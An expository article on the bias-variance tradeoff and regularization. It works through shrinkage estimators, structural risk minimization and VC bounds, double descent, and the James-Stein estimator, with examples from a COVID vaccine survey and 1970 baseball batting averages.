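# Bias, Variance and Regularization: Choosing Which Error to Accept

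## Bias, variance and error in the target

In statistics and machine learning, regularization is the practice of deliberately limiting how closely a rule fits data. A rule that fits a small sample very closely reproduces accidents of that sample along with the real pattern, so a different sample would have produced a different rule. Variance is this sensitivity to the sample. Limiting the fit reduces variance but also makes the rule systematically miss part of the real pattern, an error called bias. Regularization adds some bias in order to remove more variance.

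Bias and variance both describe error relative to what the data record. Data often record something other than what the person using them wants to know, which adds an error that neither term covers. A survey from the COVID-19 pandemic shows all three errors.

### A survey of vaccine uptake

In early 2021 a large online survey, Delphi-Facebook, asked Facebook users in the United States whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccination. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, later compared its results with official counts. For someone who wants to know how many American adults had received a first dose, the problem has these parts:

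- The goal is the quantity or behaviour that someone actually wants. Here it is the share of all US adults with a first dose.
- The proxy is the measurable stand-in that an analyst fits or optimizes in place of the goal. Here it is the share of "yes" answers among the Facebook users who respond to the invitation.
- The sample is one week's responses, about 250,000 of them.
- The estimate is the number that the analyst computes from the sample.
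- Held-out data are examples that the analyst keeps out of the fitting and uses to judge it, for instance a fifth of the week's responses.

### The identity

Let p be the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give. In the survey, p is the share of "yes" answers among everyone the same invitations could bring in. Let t be the estimate from one sample. A fresh sample of the same size would give a slightly different t, and E[t] is the average of t over all such samples.

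The variance of the estimate is E[(t − E[t])²], the average squared distance between a single estimate and the average one. The bias is E[t] − p. To see how the two combine, split the error of a single estimate into two parts:

t − p = (t − E[t]) + (E[t] − p)

Squaring the right-hand side gives the square of each bracket plus twice their product. The second bracket is a fixed number and the first averages to zero over samples, so the product also averages to zero. This leaves the bias-variance identity:

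E[(t − p)²] = (E[t] − p)² + E[(t − E[t])²]

In words, mean squared error equals squared bias plus variance.

Predicting a new outcome adds a third term, irreducible noise. Suppose p is 0.7 and an analyst must predict one more respondent's answer, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Even an analyst who knew p exactly and predicted 0.7 would miss by 0.3 if the answer was yes and by 0.7 if it was no, and the average squared miss would be 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. No choice of method lowers this noise, because it does not depend on the estimate.

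The identity also holds for rules that take an input, such as a network that maps an image to a digit. It applies at each input separately, with the average outcome for that input in place of p. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) derived the identity in this form and brought the dilemma into neural network research. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) traces the idea back to the statistician Ulf Grenander, who wrote of an "uncertainty principle" in the early 1950s.

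The k-nearest-neighbour rule, one of the methods Geman and colleagues tested, shows both errors clearly. It predicts the outcome at a given input by averaging the outcomes of the k closest training examples. With k = 1, the prediction rests on a single noisy example, so bias is low and variance is high. With k equal to the sample size, the prediction is the overall average for every input. That average hardly changes from one sample to the next, but it does not reflect any local differences.

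Raising k is a form of restraint, meaning anything that keeps a fit from following the data, or an optimizer from following the proxy, as far as it otherwise would. Restraint pulls toward a point called the anchor, which here is the overall average.

### The shrunken average

The simplest example of the tradeoff between bias and variance is estimating a single number. Suppose the true mean of some quantity is 2, and the sample mean is unbiased with a variance of 1. The data measure the right quantity, so the sample mean's only error is noise. Multiplying the sample mean by a factor c between 0 and 1 pulls it toward zero.

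The average of the shrunken estimate is 2c. Its bias is 2c − 2, so its squared bias is 4(1 − c)². Multiplying a quantity by c multiplies its variance by c², so the variance is c². The mean squared error is therefore 4(1 − c)² + c².

| Factor c | Squared bias | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no shrinkage) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
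| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.0 (always zero) | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

Setting the derivative, −8(1 − c) + 2c, to zero gives c = 0.8 as the best factor, with an error of 0.80 against 1.00 for the plain sample mean. The first small step adds the least bias for the variance it removes. Going from 1.0 to 0.9 adds 0.04 of squared bias and removes 0.19 of variance. Course notes from Carnegie Mellon University make the same general point, that a little bias can bring a large fall in variance. Below c = 0.6, the shrunken estimate is worse than the plain one.

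Rasmusen (2021), in *Understanding Shrinkage Estimators*, gives the general formula for the best factor, μ²/(μ² + σ²), where μ is the true mean and σ² is the variance. Four times as many independent observations would cut the variance in the example from 1 to 0.25 and raise the best factor to 4/4.25, or about 0.94. With more data, the estimate needs less shrinkage, and the gain from shrinking is also smaller, since the error falls only from 0.25 to about 0.235.

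Keeping c at 0.8 after collecting the extra data would give a larger error than using no shrinkage (0.32 against 0.25). Even with unlimited data, the estimate would be 1.6 instead of 2. Geman and colleagues describe the usual remedy as removing bias as the sample grows, but slowly enough that variance also goes to zero.

Rasmusen shows that the same calculation works for an anchor at any fixed number, not just zero, with the distance from the true mean to the anchor replacing μ. In the first example, an anchor at 1 would lower the best achievable error from 0.80 to 0.50. An anchor at 10 would raise it to about 0.98, so shrinking would barely help. Shrinking reduces error by making the estimate depend less on the sample, and the benefit is large only when the anchor is near the true mean.

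The best factor depends on the true mean, which the analyst does not know. Rasmusen calls the result an "oracle" estimator for this reason. In practice, the analyst can compute the estimate from part of the data under several values of c, measure the error of each on the held-out data, and keep the value with the lowest error. Cross-validation, which Geman and colleagues cite as a popular way to set the amount of smoothing, repeats this with different parts of the data held out. On average, irreducible noise adds the same amount to the measured error for every value of c, so it does not systematically favour any value.

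### Whether the two errors must trade

The identity is arithmetic and always holds, but whether bias and variance move in opposite directions depends on what the analyst changes. Neal measured both while widening neural networks (adding units to a layer) and found that both can fall together. The claim by Geman and colleagues that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance" is therefore wrong as a general rule for neural networks. Neal also points out that variance had already dipped in the largest networks of the 1992 handwriting experiments, which Geman and colleagues attributed to convergence problems and to stopping training early.

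Researchers currently think that variance can rise steeply as a model approaches the size at which it just fits every training example, then fall as the model grows further. They call the resulting curve of test error double descent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats it as consistent with the identity, because the identity does not require variance to rise steadily with model size. The effect also occurs outside modern networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) demonstrates it in a linear model and dates the first reports of it to about three decades before it was named.

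The number of parameters is a poor guide to how constrained a fit is, because part of the constraint can come from the fitting procedure. For example, when gradient descent (fitting by repeated small corrections) starts near zero in a linear model, it ends at the coefficients with the smallest overall size among those that fit the data.

Bias is also an imperfect guide to what a method can represent. It is measured from the average of many fits, and the method may be unable to produce that average in a single fit. Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, illustrate this with functions that take one value below a cut-off and another above it. The average of two such functions with different cut-offs has two steps, and it can fit better than any function with one step. Bias can therefore be zero even though no rule the method can produce is right.

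### Two things called bias

In everyday speech, "bias" refers to two different errors. The shrunken average has the first, which the analyst adds on purpose, can trace to its source, and can remove by setting c back to 1. From here on, "bias" means only this first error, the gap between the average estimate and the value that unlimited data of the same kind would give.

The second kind comes with the data. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses "bias" for the systematic difference between the outcome a decision-maker cares about and the label in the dataset. In two of its examples, a model may predict the cost of care instead of medical need, or re-arrest instead of reoffending. This gap is called target error here, meaning the difference between the goal and what unlimited proxy data would give. Adding more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

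Bradley and colleagues found that by May 2021 the Delphi-Facebook vaccine survey overestimated first-dose uptake by 17 percentage points compared with the count from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while its margins of error were too small to see on a chart. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per wave was 14 points too high. Axios-Ipsos, an online panel of about 1,000 people, was off by 4.2 points in mid-May, and its 95% intervals contained the CDC figure in 10 of 11 waves. In April 2021, the Delphi-Facebook survey estimated uptake about as accurately as a simple random sample of fewer than ten people would.

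Who answered the survey explains part of the 17-point gap. Even after weighting, the share of people without a college degree in the Facebook sample was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and these people were less likely to be vaccinated. The CDC count also contains errors because states report late, so Bradley and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming errors of 5% or 10% in the count. Errors of that size are too small to explain the gap.

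The survey's operators replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They dispute that any single number can sum up a survey's quality for every purpose, and they argue that the framework leaves out non-sampling errors. They accept that their survey systematically overestimated vaccination and that a large sample does not guarantee accuracy.

The error against a goal g is t − g = (t − E[t]) + (E[t] − p) + (p − g). The usual identity is computed against p, so it squares and averages only the first two brackets and omits the target error, p − g. An analyst can therefore reduce squared bias and variance as far as possible and still be 17 points out. Restraint may or may not reduce the target error.

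Errors in the data that average out are not target error. For example, some respondents may tick the wrong box at random, and if mistakes in one direction cancel mistakes in the other, they average out as responses accumulate. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) reports that analysts often assume the errors in proxy labels are of this kind, and cites the difference between arrest and offending as one that is not random.

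A proxy can be biased even when it correlates closely with the goal. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms heavy correlates perfectly with true weight. *proxymate* (2026), which deals with stand-in outcomes in science and industry, warns that estimates based on strongly correlated proxies can be systematically off and their confidence intervals can be wrong.

Held-out data do not reveal target error if they come from the same source as the rest of the data. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto describe the average loss on an unseen test set as an approximation of performance on the distribution that generated the data. For the survey, that distribution is Facebook users who respond. A held-out fifth of one week's answers, about 50,000, would have matched the estimate from the other four-fifths to well within one percentage point. The CDC's separate count of doses revealed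 the 17-point error.

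## Limiting the set of rules: structural risk minimization

Shrinking an average restrains an estimate after the data have produced it, but an analyst can also restrain a fit beforehand by limiting the set of rules the method may choose from. Structural risk minimization is a procedure for deciding how large that set should be ("risk" is the statistical term for expected error). The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis set it out in their 1974 book *Theory of Pattern Recognition*. The analyst calculates a penalty for the flexibility of each set of rules and adds it to the error on the training examples, so the procedure needs no held-out data.

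### The procedure

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of a shopper who wants to predict whether a mango is good from its colour and softness. The shopper has tasted n mangoes from a market. Each one is a point on a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, and a rule divides the square into good and bad regions. The training error is the share of tasted mangoes that the rule puts in the wrong region. The true error is the probability that the rule misclassifies the next mango from the same market.

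The shopper would proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, arrange the possible rules in nested classes, each containing the one before. Straight lines could form the smallest class, followed by second-degree curves and then third-degree curves.
2. In each class, find the rule with the lowest training error.
3. For each class, calculate a charge for its capacity, meaning its flexibility in fitting any set of labels. The charge grows with capacity and falls as the number of mangoes grows.
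4. Add the charge to the training error and keep the rule with the lowest sum.

Structural risk minimization penalizes larger classes of rules, which pulls the choice toward the smallest class. Without the penalty, the method would always choose the largest class, because that class contains every rule in the smaller ones and its best training error is therefore at least as low.

Some of that low training error is luck. A rule that guesses at random has one chance in 1,024 of judging all ten mangoes correctly. Among 1,000 such rules guessing independently, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 62%. That rule would have zero training error but a true error of one half. A large sample makes such a gap very unlikely for a single rule fixed in advance, but the shopper picks a rule because it did well on the data. The penalty must therefore be large enough to cover the gap between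 training error and true error for every rule in the class at once.

### VC dimension

Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured the flexibility of a class of rules by looking at the different ways it can label a set of points. Counting the rules would not work, because even a simple class such as straight lines contains infinitely many. The VC dimension, named after them, is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way.

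Three points on the mango square have eight possible labellings as good or bad. If the points do not all lie on one line, then for each labelling there is a straight line that produces it. For four points, straight lines can never produce all 16 labellings. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, no line separates it from all of them. The VC dimension of straight lines on the square is therefore 3.

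Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that training errors approach true errors for all the rules in a class at once, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the class has a finite VC dimension. The number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the VC dimension divided by the square of the gap the analyst will tolerate between training and true error, so halving that gap takes about four times as many examples (van Erven, 2026, *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*).

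The class of lines on the square has three adjustable numbers and a VC dimension of three. Van Erven notes that the VC dimension equals the number of adjustable numbers for some classes but not for all. For example, the rules that label a point x as good wherever sin(αx) is positive have only one adjustable number, α, but their VC dimension is infinite. A large enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to produce any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

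A class of intricate rules can also have low capacity. Labelling four points in every possible way takes 16 rules, so a class of eight rules cannot have a VC dimension above 3, however intricate each rule is. As Sterkenburg and colleagues stress, capacity is a property of the class, not of the individual rules in it.

### A worked bound

One standard version of the bound holds with a probability of at least 95%:

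true error ≤ training error + √((h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/0.05))/n)

Here h is the VC dimension, n is the number of training examples, and 0.05 is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The square root term is the capacity penalty.

Suppose an analyst has three nested classes with VC dimensions of 10, 100 and 1,000, whose best rules have training errors of 0.20, 0.08 and 0.00. For simplicity, suppose these errors stay the same as the sample grows.

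| VC dimension | Training error | Charge at n = 10,000 | Sum | Charge at n = 100,000 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 10,000 examples the smallest class has the lowest sum, and with 100,000 the middle class does. With a million examples the sums would be about 0.21, 0.11 and 0.09, so the largest class would have the lowest. As with the shrunken average, the best amount of restraint decreases as data accumulate.

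Strictly, the formula covers only one class chosen in advance. To cover all three at once, the analyst splits the 5% chance of failure equally among them, replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/3. This raises each sum by less than 0.001. Even with a hundred classes, the increase would be less than 0.003.

The sums are cautious upper limits on the true error, and the method picks the class with the lowest limit, which need not be the class with the lowest error. At n = 10,000, the limit for the largest class is 0.63, while tossing a coin would give an error of 0.50. The rule from that class might still be excellent, but this bound is too loose to show it. Once the VC dimension passes about 37% of the sample size, the penalty alone exceeds 1 and the limit is uninformative.

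The bound is this loose because it has to hold for every source of data and every rule in the class, including the rule whose error on the sample falls furthest below its true error. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the capacity of a deep network is hard to calculate precisely, and that people who design learning methods do not use such bounds directly.

Held-out data usually give a much tighter estimate of a rule's true error. Suppose the analyst keeps back 2,000 of the 10,000 examples, fits a rule to the rest and tests it once on the 2,000. By a standard inequality, the measured error is within about 0.03 of the true error with 95% probability. The capacity of the class does not matter, because the held-out examples played no part in choosing the rule. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) reports that even the best current bounds for neural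 networks are significantly weaker than estimates from such a split.

The theory still helps justify penalizing flexibility. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that it does not assume the truth is simple. An analyst who wants a guarantee from a flexible set of rules must give up some fit in exchange for lower capacity, even if the truth is complicated. The same reasoning applies to common penalties such as weight decay, which discourages large coefficients.

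The two quantities in this trade-off are closely related to bias and variance. A small class may contain no good rule, and the error of its best rule is called approximation error. In a large class, noise in the sample may prevent the analyst from finding the best rule, and the resulting loss is called estimation error. The capacity penalty limits only the estimation error. No formula gives the approximation error in advance, so the analyst has to use knowledge of the problem to judge whether a class is wide enough. The guarantee also covers only new examples from the same source, with the same kind of labels, so it does not cover target error.

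### Double descent

In the classical picture, test error (the error on new examples) follows a U-shape as the class of rules grows, falling while the class is too small and rising once it is too large. Modern neural networks often fit every training example, which puts them on the "too large" side of the curve, where test error should be high, yet they still predict well.

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) measured test error well past that point. One experiment used 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their model passed each image through N fixed, randomly chosen wave functions and fitted only the weights that combine the results. When many sets of weights fitted the training images perfectly, they chose the set whose weights were smallest overall.

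As the number of features N grew, test error first followed the classical U-shape. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit all 10,000 training images and could not classify new digits at all. Beyond the peak, test error fell below the lowest point of the U. A version of the model with infinitely many features did better than any finite one.

Belkin and colleagues found a similar curve for a network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 images of digits. Test error peaked at about 40,000 parameters (4,000 images × 10 possible digits), or roughly 50 hidden units. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Test error peaked near the size at which the network began to fit its training data, then fell steadily. The network with 4.15 million parameters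 classified 72.0% of test images correctly.

Such curves show total error, so they do not establish which part of it rises and falls. Neal makes this point about the double descent papers and argues that a test of the tradeoff has to measure bias and variance directly. Both can be calculated in linear regression. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) study a case with 500 coefficients, whose true values have an overall size of 1, and noise with a variance of 0.25. The table shows the expected test error from their formula at several sample sizes. The model stays fixed as data is added, so the threshold is the same one but is crossed from the other direction.

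| Training examples | Squared bias, no penalty | Variance, no penalty | Test error, no penalty | Test error, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 400 | 0.04 | 1.17 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 490 | 0.00 | 13.63 | 13.88 | 0.65 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

Test error includes the irreducible noise of 0.25, and the last column uses a large-sample approximation. Without a penalty, the peak consists almost entirely of variance. With 490 examples and 500 coefficients, the model can only just fit the data, and it needs very large coefficients to reproduce the noise. Near the threshold, the fitted model is far worse than always predicting zero, which would give a test error of 1.25.

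The last column adds a penalty on the squared size of the coefficients, at the strength that minimizes expected error, and the peak disappears. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that in this setting, where the inputs are independent and equally spread in all directions, the test error of the tuned model never rises as data are added. They proved the same for increasing model size in a closely related setting. In experiments with five-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, tuned weight decay also removed most of the peak, though the best strength varied with network size.

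Tuning does not always help in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues built an example with one clean input and one rare, very noisy input, where the same penalty applies to both. Even with the best penalty, the expected error rose from below 8.157 with one training example to above 8.179 with two. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) discusses cases in which test error falls, rises and falls again as the penalty strength changes, so a search that stops at the first low point can miss a better one.

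The peak is therefore mostly a consequence of too little restraint. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that researchers no longer expect to see double descent under common practice, which includes stopping training early. However, removing the peak does not bring back the U-shape. In the settings where Nakkiran and colleagues proved their results, a larger tuned model is never worse than a smaller one, so an analyst has no reason to look for an intermediate size. Restraining the fit is still good advice in light of double descent, but limiting the number of parameters is no longer a good way to do it.

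### What counts as capacity

A common reply to double descent is that parameter count is the wrong measure of capacity. Belkin and colleagues plotted their results against the number of parameters, but those results suggest that the larger models were simpler in another sense. When they fitted a curve to ten points, the size of the coefficients (scaled for the number of features) was about 695 with 40 features and about 159 with 4,000. Both curves passed through every point, and the one with more features was smoother. A larger class contains more rules that fit the points perfectly, so it can include one with smaller coefficients.

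Structural risk minimization also works when classes are ordered by the size of the coefficients instead of their number. Van Erven gives a bound for linear regression in which the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most B. For a given B, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so going from a thousand inputs to a million less than doubles it.

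*A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) extended the reply by replacing parameter count with an effective number of parameters, which turns the double-descent curve back into a U for several methods. It did not cover deep networks. Allerbo and Schön, in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), object that this measure is implicitly defined through the prediction error, so double descent could never have appeared.

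Allerbo and Schön propose a measure based on how independently a model can set its predictions for different inputs. For the k-nearest-neighbour rule it equals 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1). It falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0 at k = n. They then repeated the experiments of Belkin and colleagues with this measure on the horizontal axis:

- For the random-feature model and for random forests (averages of many decision trees), the second descent remained.
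- For neural networks, it disappeared, because the largest networks turned out to be less complex than some smaller ones.
- For the original MNIST network, the second descent may be an artifact. Belkin and colleagues started each small network from the trained weights of the previous one but started the large networks from random weights, and the second descent began exactly where they switched.

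The reply is therefore right about the networks in these experiments but does not explain away double descent in general. Structural risk minimization also requires an analyst to rank classes before seeing the data, and the new measure cannot be used to do this for neural networks because it depends on the whole course of training.

In 2017 Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels of training images with random ones, and standard networks still fitted nearly all of them. The networks' accuracy on test images was then no better than chance, but the same networks generalized well when trained on the true labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that capacity bounds based on a network's architecture alone are usually too weak to explain this.

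Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the experiment also rules out a more careful defence, that training only ever reaches a small, simple part of the class. If training were limited in this way, the networks could not have fitted random labels. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the usual explicit regularizers, and accuracy on real data fell only slightly.

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, so even the best possible rule disagrees with 10% of new labels. A network that fits every training label then has a training error of zero and a true error of at least 0.10, however much data it is trained on. Any bound on the gap between these errors that holds for every rule in a class containing the network must therefore be at least 0.10, even if the network predicts as well as possible.

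### Preferring rules instead of excluding them

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that none of this requires a new theory. He thinks the mistake is to treat restraint as excluding rules. He recommends combining a very flexible set of rules with a "soft inductive bias", a preference for some rules over others that fit equally well.

Wilson's main example is a polynomial with a penalty that grows with the power of each term. The fit keeps the higher terms near zero if the data lie on a straight line, and uses them as needed if the data have more structure. Wilson compared a second-degree polynomial, an ordinary fifteenth-degree polynomial and a fifteenth-degree polynomial with this penalty on three problems of varying difficulty. The penalized polynomial did at least as well as the other two at every sample size. He therefore calls the word "trade-off"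 a misnomer, since a flexible model with the right preferences can have both low bias and low variance.

Wilson also gives a bound that charges each rule separately. Before seeing the data, the analyst assigns every rule a weight P, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. With a probability of at least 95%, every rule then satisfies:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P) + ln(1/0.05))/(2n))

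The number of rules in the set does not appear in the bound. One way to assign weights is by description length, giving lower weights to rules that take more bits to store. With 50,000 training images, a rule that compresses to 1,000 bits has a penalty of about 0.08. A network with a million weights, stored at 16 bits each without compression, has a penalty of more than 10, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is therefore informative only if trained networks compress very well.

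According to Wilson, trained networks do compress well, and larger ones often compress better than smaller ones. He cites Lotfi and colleagues, who used bounds of this family to show that, with at least 95% probability, a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. He does not think the training procedure is the main source of the preference for compressible rules. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew network weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalized about as well as trained ones. Wilson's explanation is that most of the settings that fit the data well in a large network also generalize, by a wide margin.

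In a 2026 response to accounts of this kind, Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the classical theory proves a link between the capacity of a class of rules and good generalization. The newer accounts rely instead on the simplicity of individual rules, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for that. A rule that has a short description in one language can have a long one in another, and nothing in the learning problem settles which language to use. In their view, calling a preference for short rules "simplicity" hides a substantive assumption about the world.

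*Solomonoff induction* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about an idealized method that Wilson uses as a model, which considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can carry out this method. Any method a computer can carry out favours some rules over others, and some measure of description length will make its preferences look like a preference for simplicity.

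Wilson's bound applies to individual rules, so the response is too strong if it means that no guarantee is available for them. The bound is structural risk minimization with each class reduced to a single rule. If an analyst fixes the weights in advance and then finds a rule that fits well and has a small penalty, the guarantee is valid whatever language defined the weights. But the theorem holds for every choice of weights and gives no reason to expect that a rule with a high weight will fit the data. An analyst can use it to certify a particular network after training, but it does not explain why training on real photographs produces a compressible network. The response is still correct on that question, and Wilson himself describes the stronger tendency of larger networks to learn compressible rules as an open question.

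### Theorem or tendency

Wilson's polynomial and the networks that Neal widened show that an analyst can sometimes lower bias and variance together. However, Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020) prove in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off* that, for several standard problems, there is a limit to this that no method can get past.

They compare two possible truths that produce nearly the same data. An estimator with little bias must give clearly different answers on average in the two cases. It can do this only by reacting strongly to small differences in the data, which makes it react strongly to noise as well. An estimator with low bias for every possible truth must therefore have high variance for at least some of them.

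A much older result, the Cramér-Rao bound, gives the simplest version. For an estimator of a single number θ, it says that

variance ≥ (1 + B′)²/F

where B′ is the rate at which the bias changes as θ changes, and F measures how much information the data carry about θ. For the shrunken average, the bias is (c − 1)θ, so B′ is c − 1. The sample mean in that example had a variance of 1, which corresponds to F = 1. The variance must then be at least c², which is exactly the variance that the shrunken average has. No other estimator with the same bias can do better.

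In that problem, removing the bias completely raises the variance only to 1, and the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber note that this is typical when the number of parameters is fixed and small compared with the sample, because there are then many observations for each parameter. They would not say that such problems have a bias-variance tradeoff, since unbiased estimators with finite variance can exist.

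An analyst estimating a whole curve from noisy data has almost no observations at exactly the point of interest and has to rely on neighbouring points, where the curve may have a different height. In almost all of the settings studied, no unbiased estimator has finite variance. Forcing the bias to shrink faster than the best achievable rate of error for the problem makes the variance grow without limit in comparison. This result applies to every method, including networks with more parameters than data.

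The limit is weaker when the unknown is a long list of numbers, only a few of which are nonzero. Reducing the bias below a small enough multiple of the best achievable error still makes the variance much too large. But a method with the best achievable error can have a variance far smaller than its squared bias, so the usual advice to balance the two does not apply. *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023), a later paper on the same approach, describes this as a case where the tradeoff does not always hold.

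In certain problems, the tradeoff is a theorem that limits how low bias and variance can be together. In practice, enlarging a model or weakening a penalty tends to lower bias and raise variance, but does not always do so. A method that is still far from the limit can reduce both errors, so a wider network can improve on a narrow one without contradicting the lower bounds.

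## Shrinkage: pulling estimates toward a fixed point

The best factor for shrinking the average depends on the true mean, which the analyst does not know. But when analysts estimate three or more quantities at once, they can learn enough about the right factor from the combined measurements to lower the total error, whatever the true values are. Stein proved that such an improvement exists in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean of a Multivariate Normal* (1956). James and Stein published a simple formula for it in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961).

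### The James–Stein estimator

Suppose an analyst measures d quantities once each, with independent, normally distributed noise of variance s². Let x be the list of measurements and |x|² the sum of their squares. The plain estimate of each quantity is its measurement. The expected squared error is s² per quantity, or ds² in total.

Noise adds about ds² to the sum of squares, so the measurements as a group lie further from zero than the true values. If 100 true values all equal 1 and s² is 1, the squares of the true values sum to 100, but the squares of the measurements sum to about 200. Rasmusen's formula for the best factor, applied to the whole list, divides the true values' sum of squares by the measurements' sum of squares and gives 0.5. The analyst can calculate the measurements' sum, |x|², and estimate the true values' sum by subtracting ds² from it. The resulting factor is 1 − ds²/|x|²,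 which Stein derived as an approximation for large d.

James and Stein's formula has d − 2 in place of d:

estimate = (1 − (d − 2)s²/|x|²)x

To see where d − 2 comes from, put an unspecified number b in its place. James and Stein showed that the total expected squared error is then

ds² − (2(d − 2)b − b²) s⁴ E[1/|x|²]

In the first bracket, 2(d − 2)b represents the reduction in error from moving the estimates toward zero, and b² represents the increase. The net reduction is largest at b = d − 2. With two quantities, the first term is zero and only the increase remains, so the formula needs at least three. Stein also proved that with one or two quantities, no other estimator can match the plain one for all true values and beat it for some.

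The gain is largest when all the true values are zero. Then E[1/|x|²] equals 1/((d − 2)s²), so the total error is ds² − (d − 2)s² = 2s². For ten quantities, the total error is 2s², compared with 10s² for the plain estimate.

The gain gets smaller as the true values move away from zero but never disappears. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives an upper limit on the total error. The limit is about 6.4s² if each of the ten true values is one noise standard deviation from zero, and about 9.3s² if each is three.

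The total error also stays below ds² if the analyst shrinks toward a different anchor, which can be any list of guesses made before seeing the data. Poor guesses only make the improvement in total error tiny, because when the measurements are far from the anchor, |x|² (now measured from the anchor) is large and the factor is close to 1. The fixed factor of 0.8 in the earlier example lacked this protection. When |x|² is very small, the formula gives a negative factor, which would push the estimates past the anchor. Setting the factor to zero in those cases lowers the error further.

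The result seems paradoxical because the quantities can be unrelated. The formula might combine a rainfall total, a batting average and the weight of a parcel, each scaled to have the same noise. The rainfall measurement helps the analyst judge how far measurements in this list tend to lie from their anchors compared with the noise, but it contains no information about the parcel's weight. Stein points out that the other quantities cannot make the task easier for someone who cares about only one. The lower total error must therefore come with a larger error for some individual quantities in some cases.

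### Eighteen baseball players

Statisticians were slow to use the new estimator, partly because they doubted that it would help much. Efron and Morris report that John Tukey, a leading statistician, had estimated that it would reduce error by no more than ten percent in practical situations. They tested this on 18 major league baseball players from the 1970 season, predicting each player's batting average (hits divided by official times at bat) for the rest of the season from his first 45 at bats.

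Efron and Morris wanted the sample to include Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter, because they expected an extreme case to count against shrinkage. Clemente had batted 45 times by late April. The other 17 were all the players the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at bats on either of two dates. The players needed equal numbers of at bats because the formula assumes equal noise.

Efron and Morris used the average of the 18 players, .265, as the anchor. Estimating the anchor from the same data uses up one degree of freedom, so the formula has d − 3 in place of d − 2. The resulting factor was 0.209, so each player's estimate kept about a fifth of his early average's distance from the group average. Under the model, nearly four-fifths of the variance among the early averages was luck.

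| Player | First 45 at bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Swoboda | .244 | .259 | .230 |
| E. Rodriguez | .222 | .254 | .226 |
| Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |
| Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |

Efron and Morris measured errors on a transformed scale on which each player's early average has a noise variance of about 1. The plain averages had a total squared error of 17.56, close to the expected 18. The shrunken estimates' total was 5.01, less than a third as much. They were closer to the truth for 15 of the 18 players, all except Clemente, Swoboda and Rodriguez.

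Clemente's early average missed his later one by .054, and the shrunken estimate missed by .056. These errors are close only because he had been lucky in April. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a textbook chapter, estimates the average effect of shrinkage by treating each player's later average as his true ability and simulating 1,000 sets of 90 at bats. Shrinkage cut the total mean squared error from .0384 to .0235 but raised Clemente's typical error from .049 to .077. All 1,000 of his shrunken estimates were below his true .346. Shrinkage made estimates worse on average for only four players, the two best hitters and the two worst.

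Stein calculated that if one true value lies far from the anchor and all the others lie on it, shrinkage can raise the outlier's expected squared error to about d/4 times that of its plain measurement. With 18 players, that is roughly 4.6 times.

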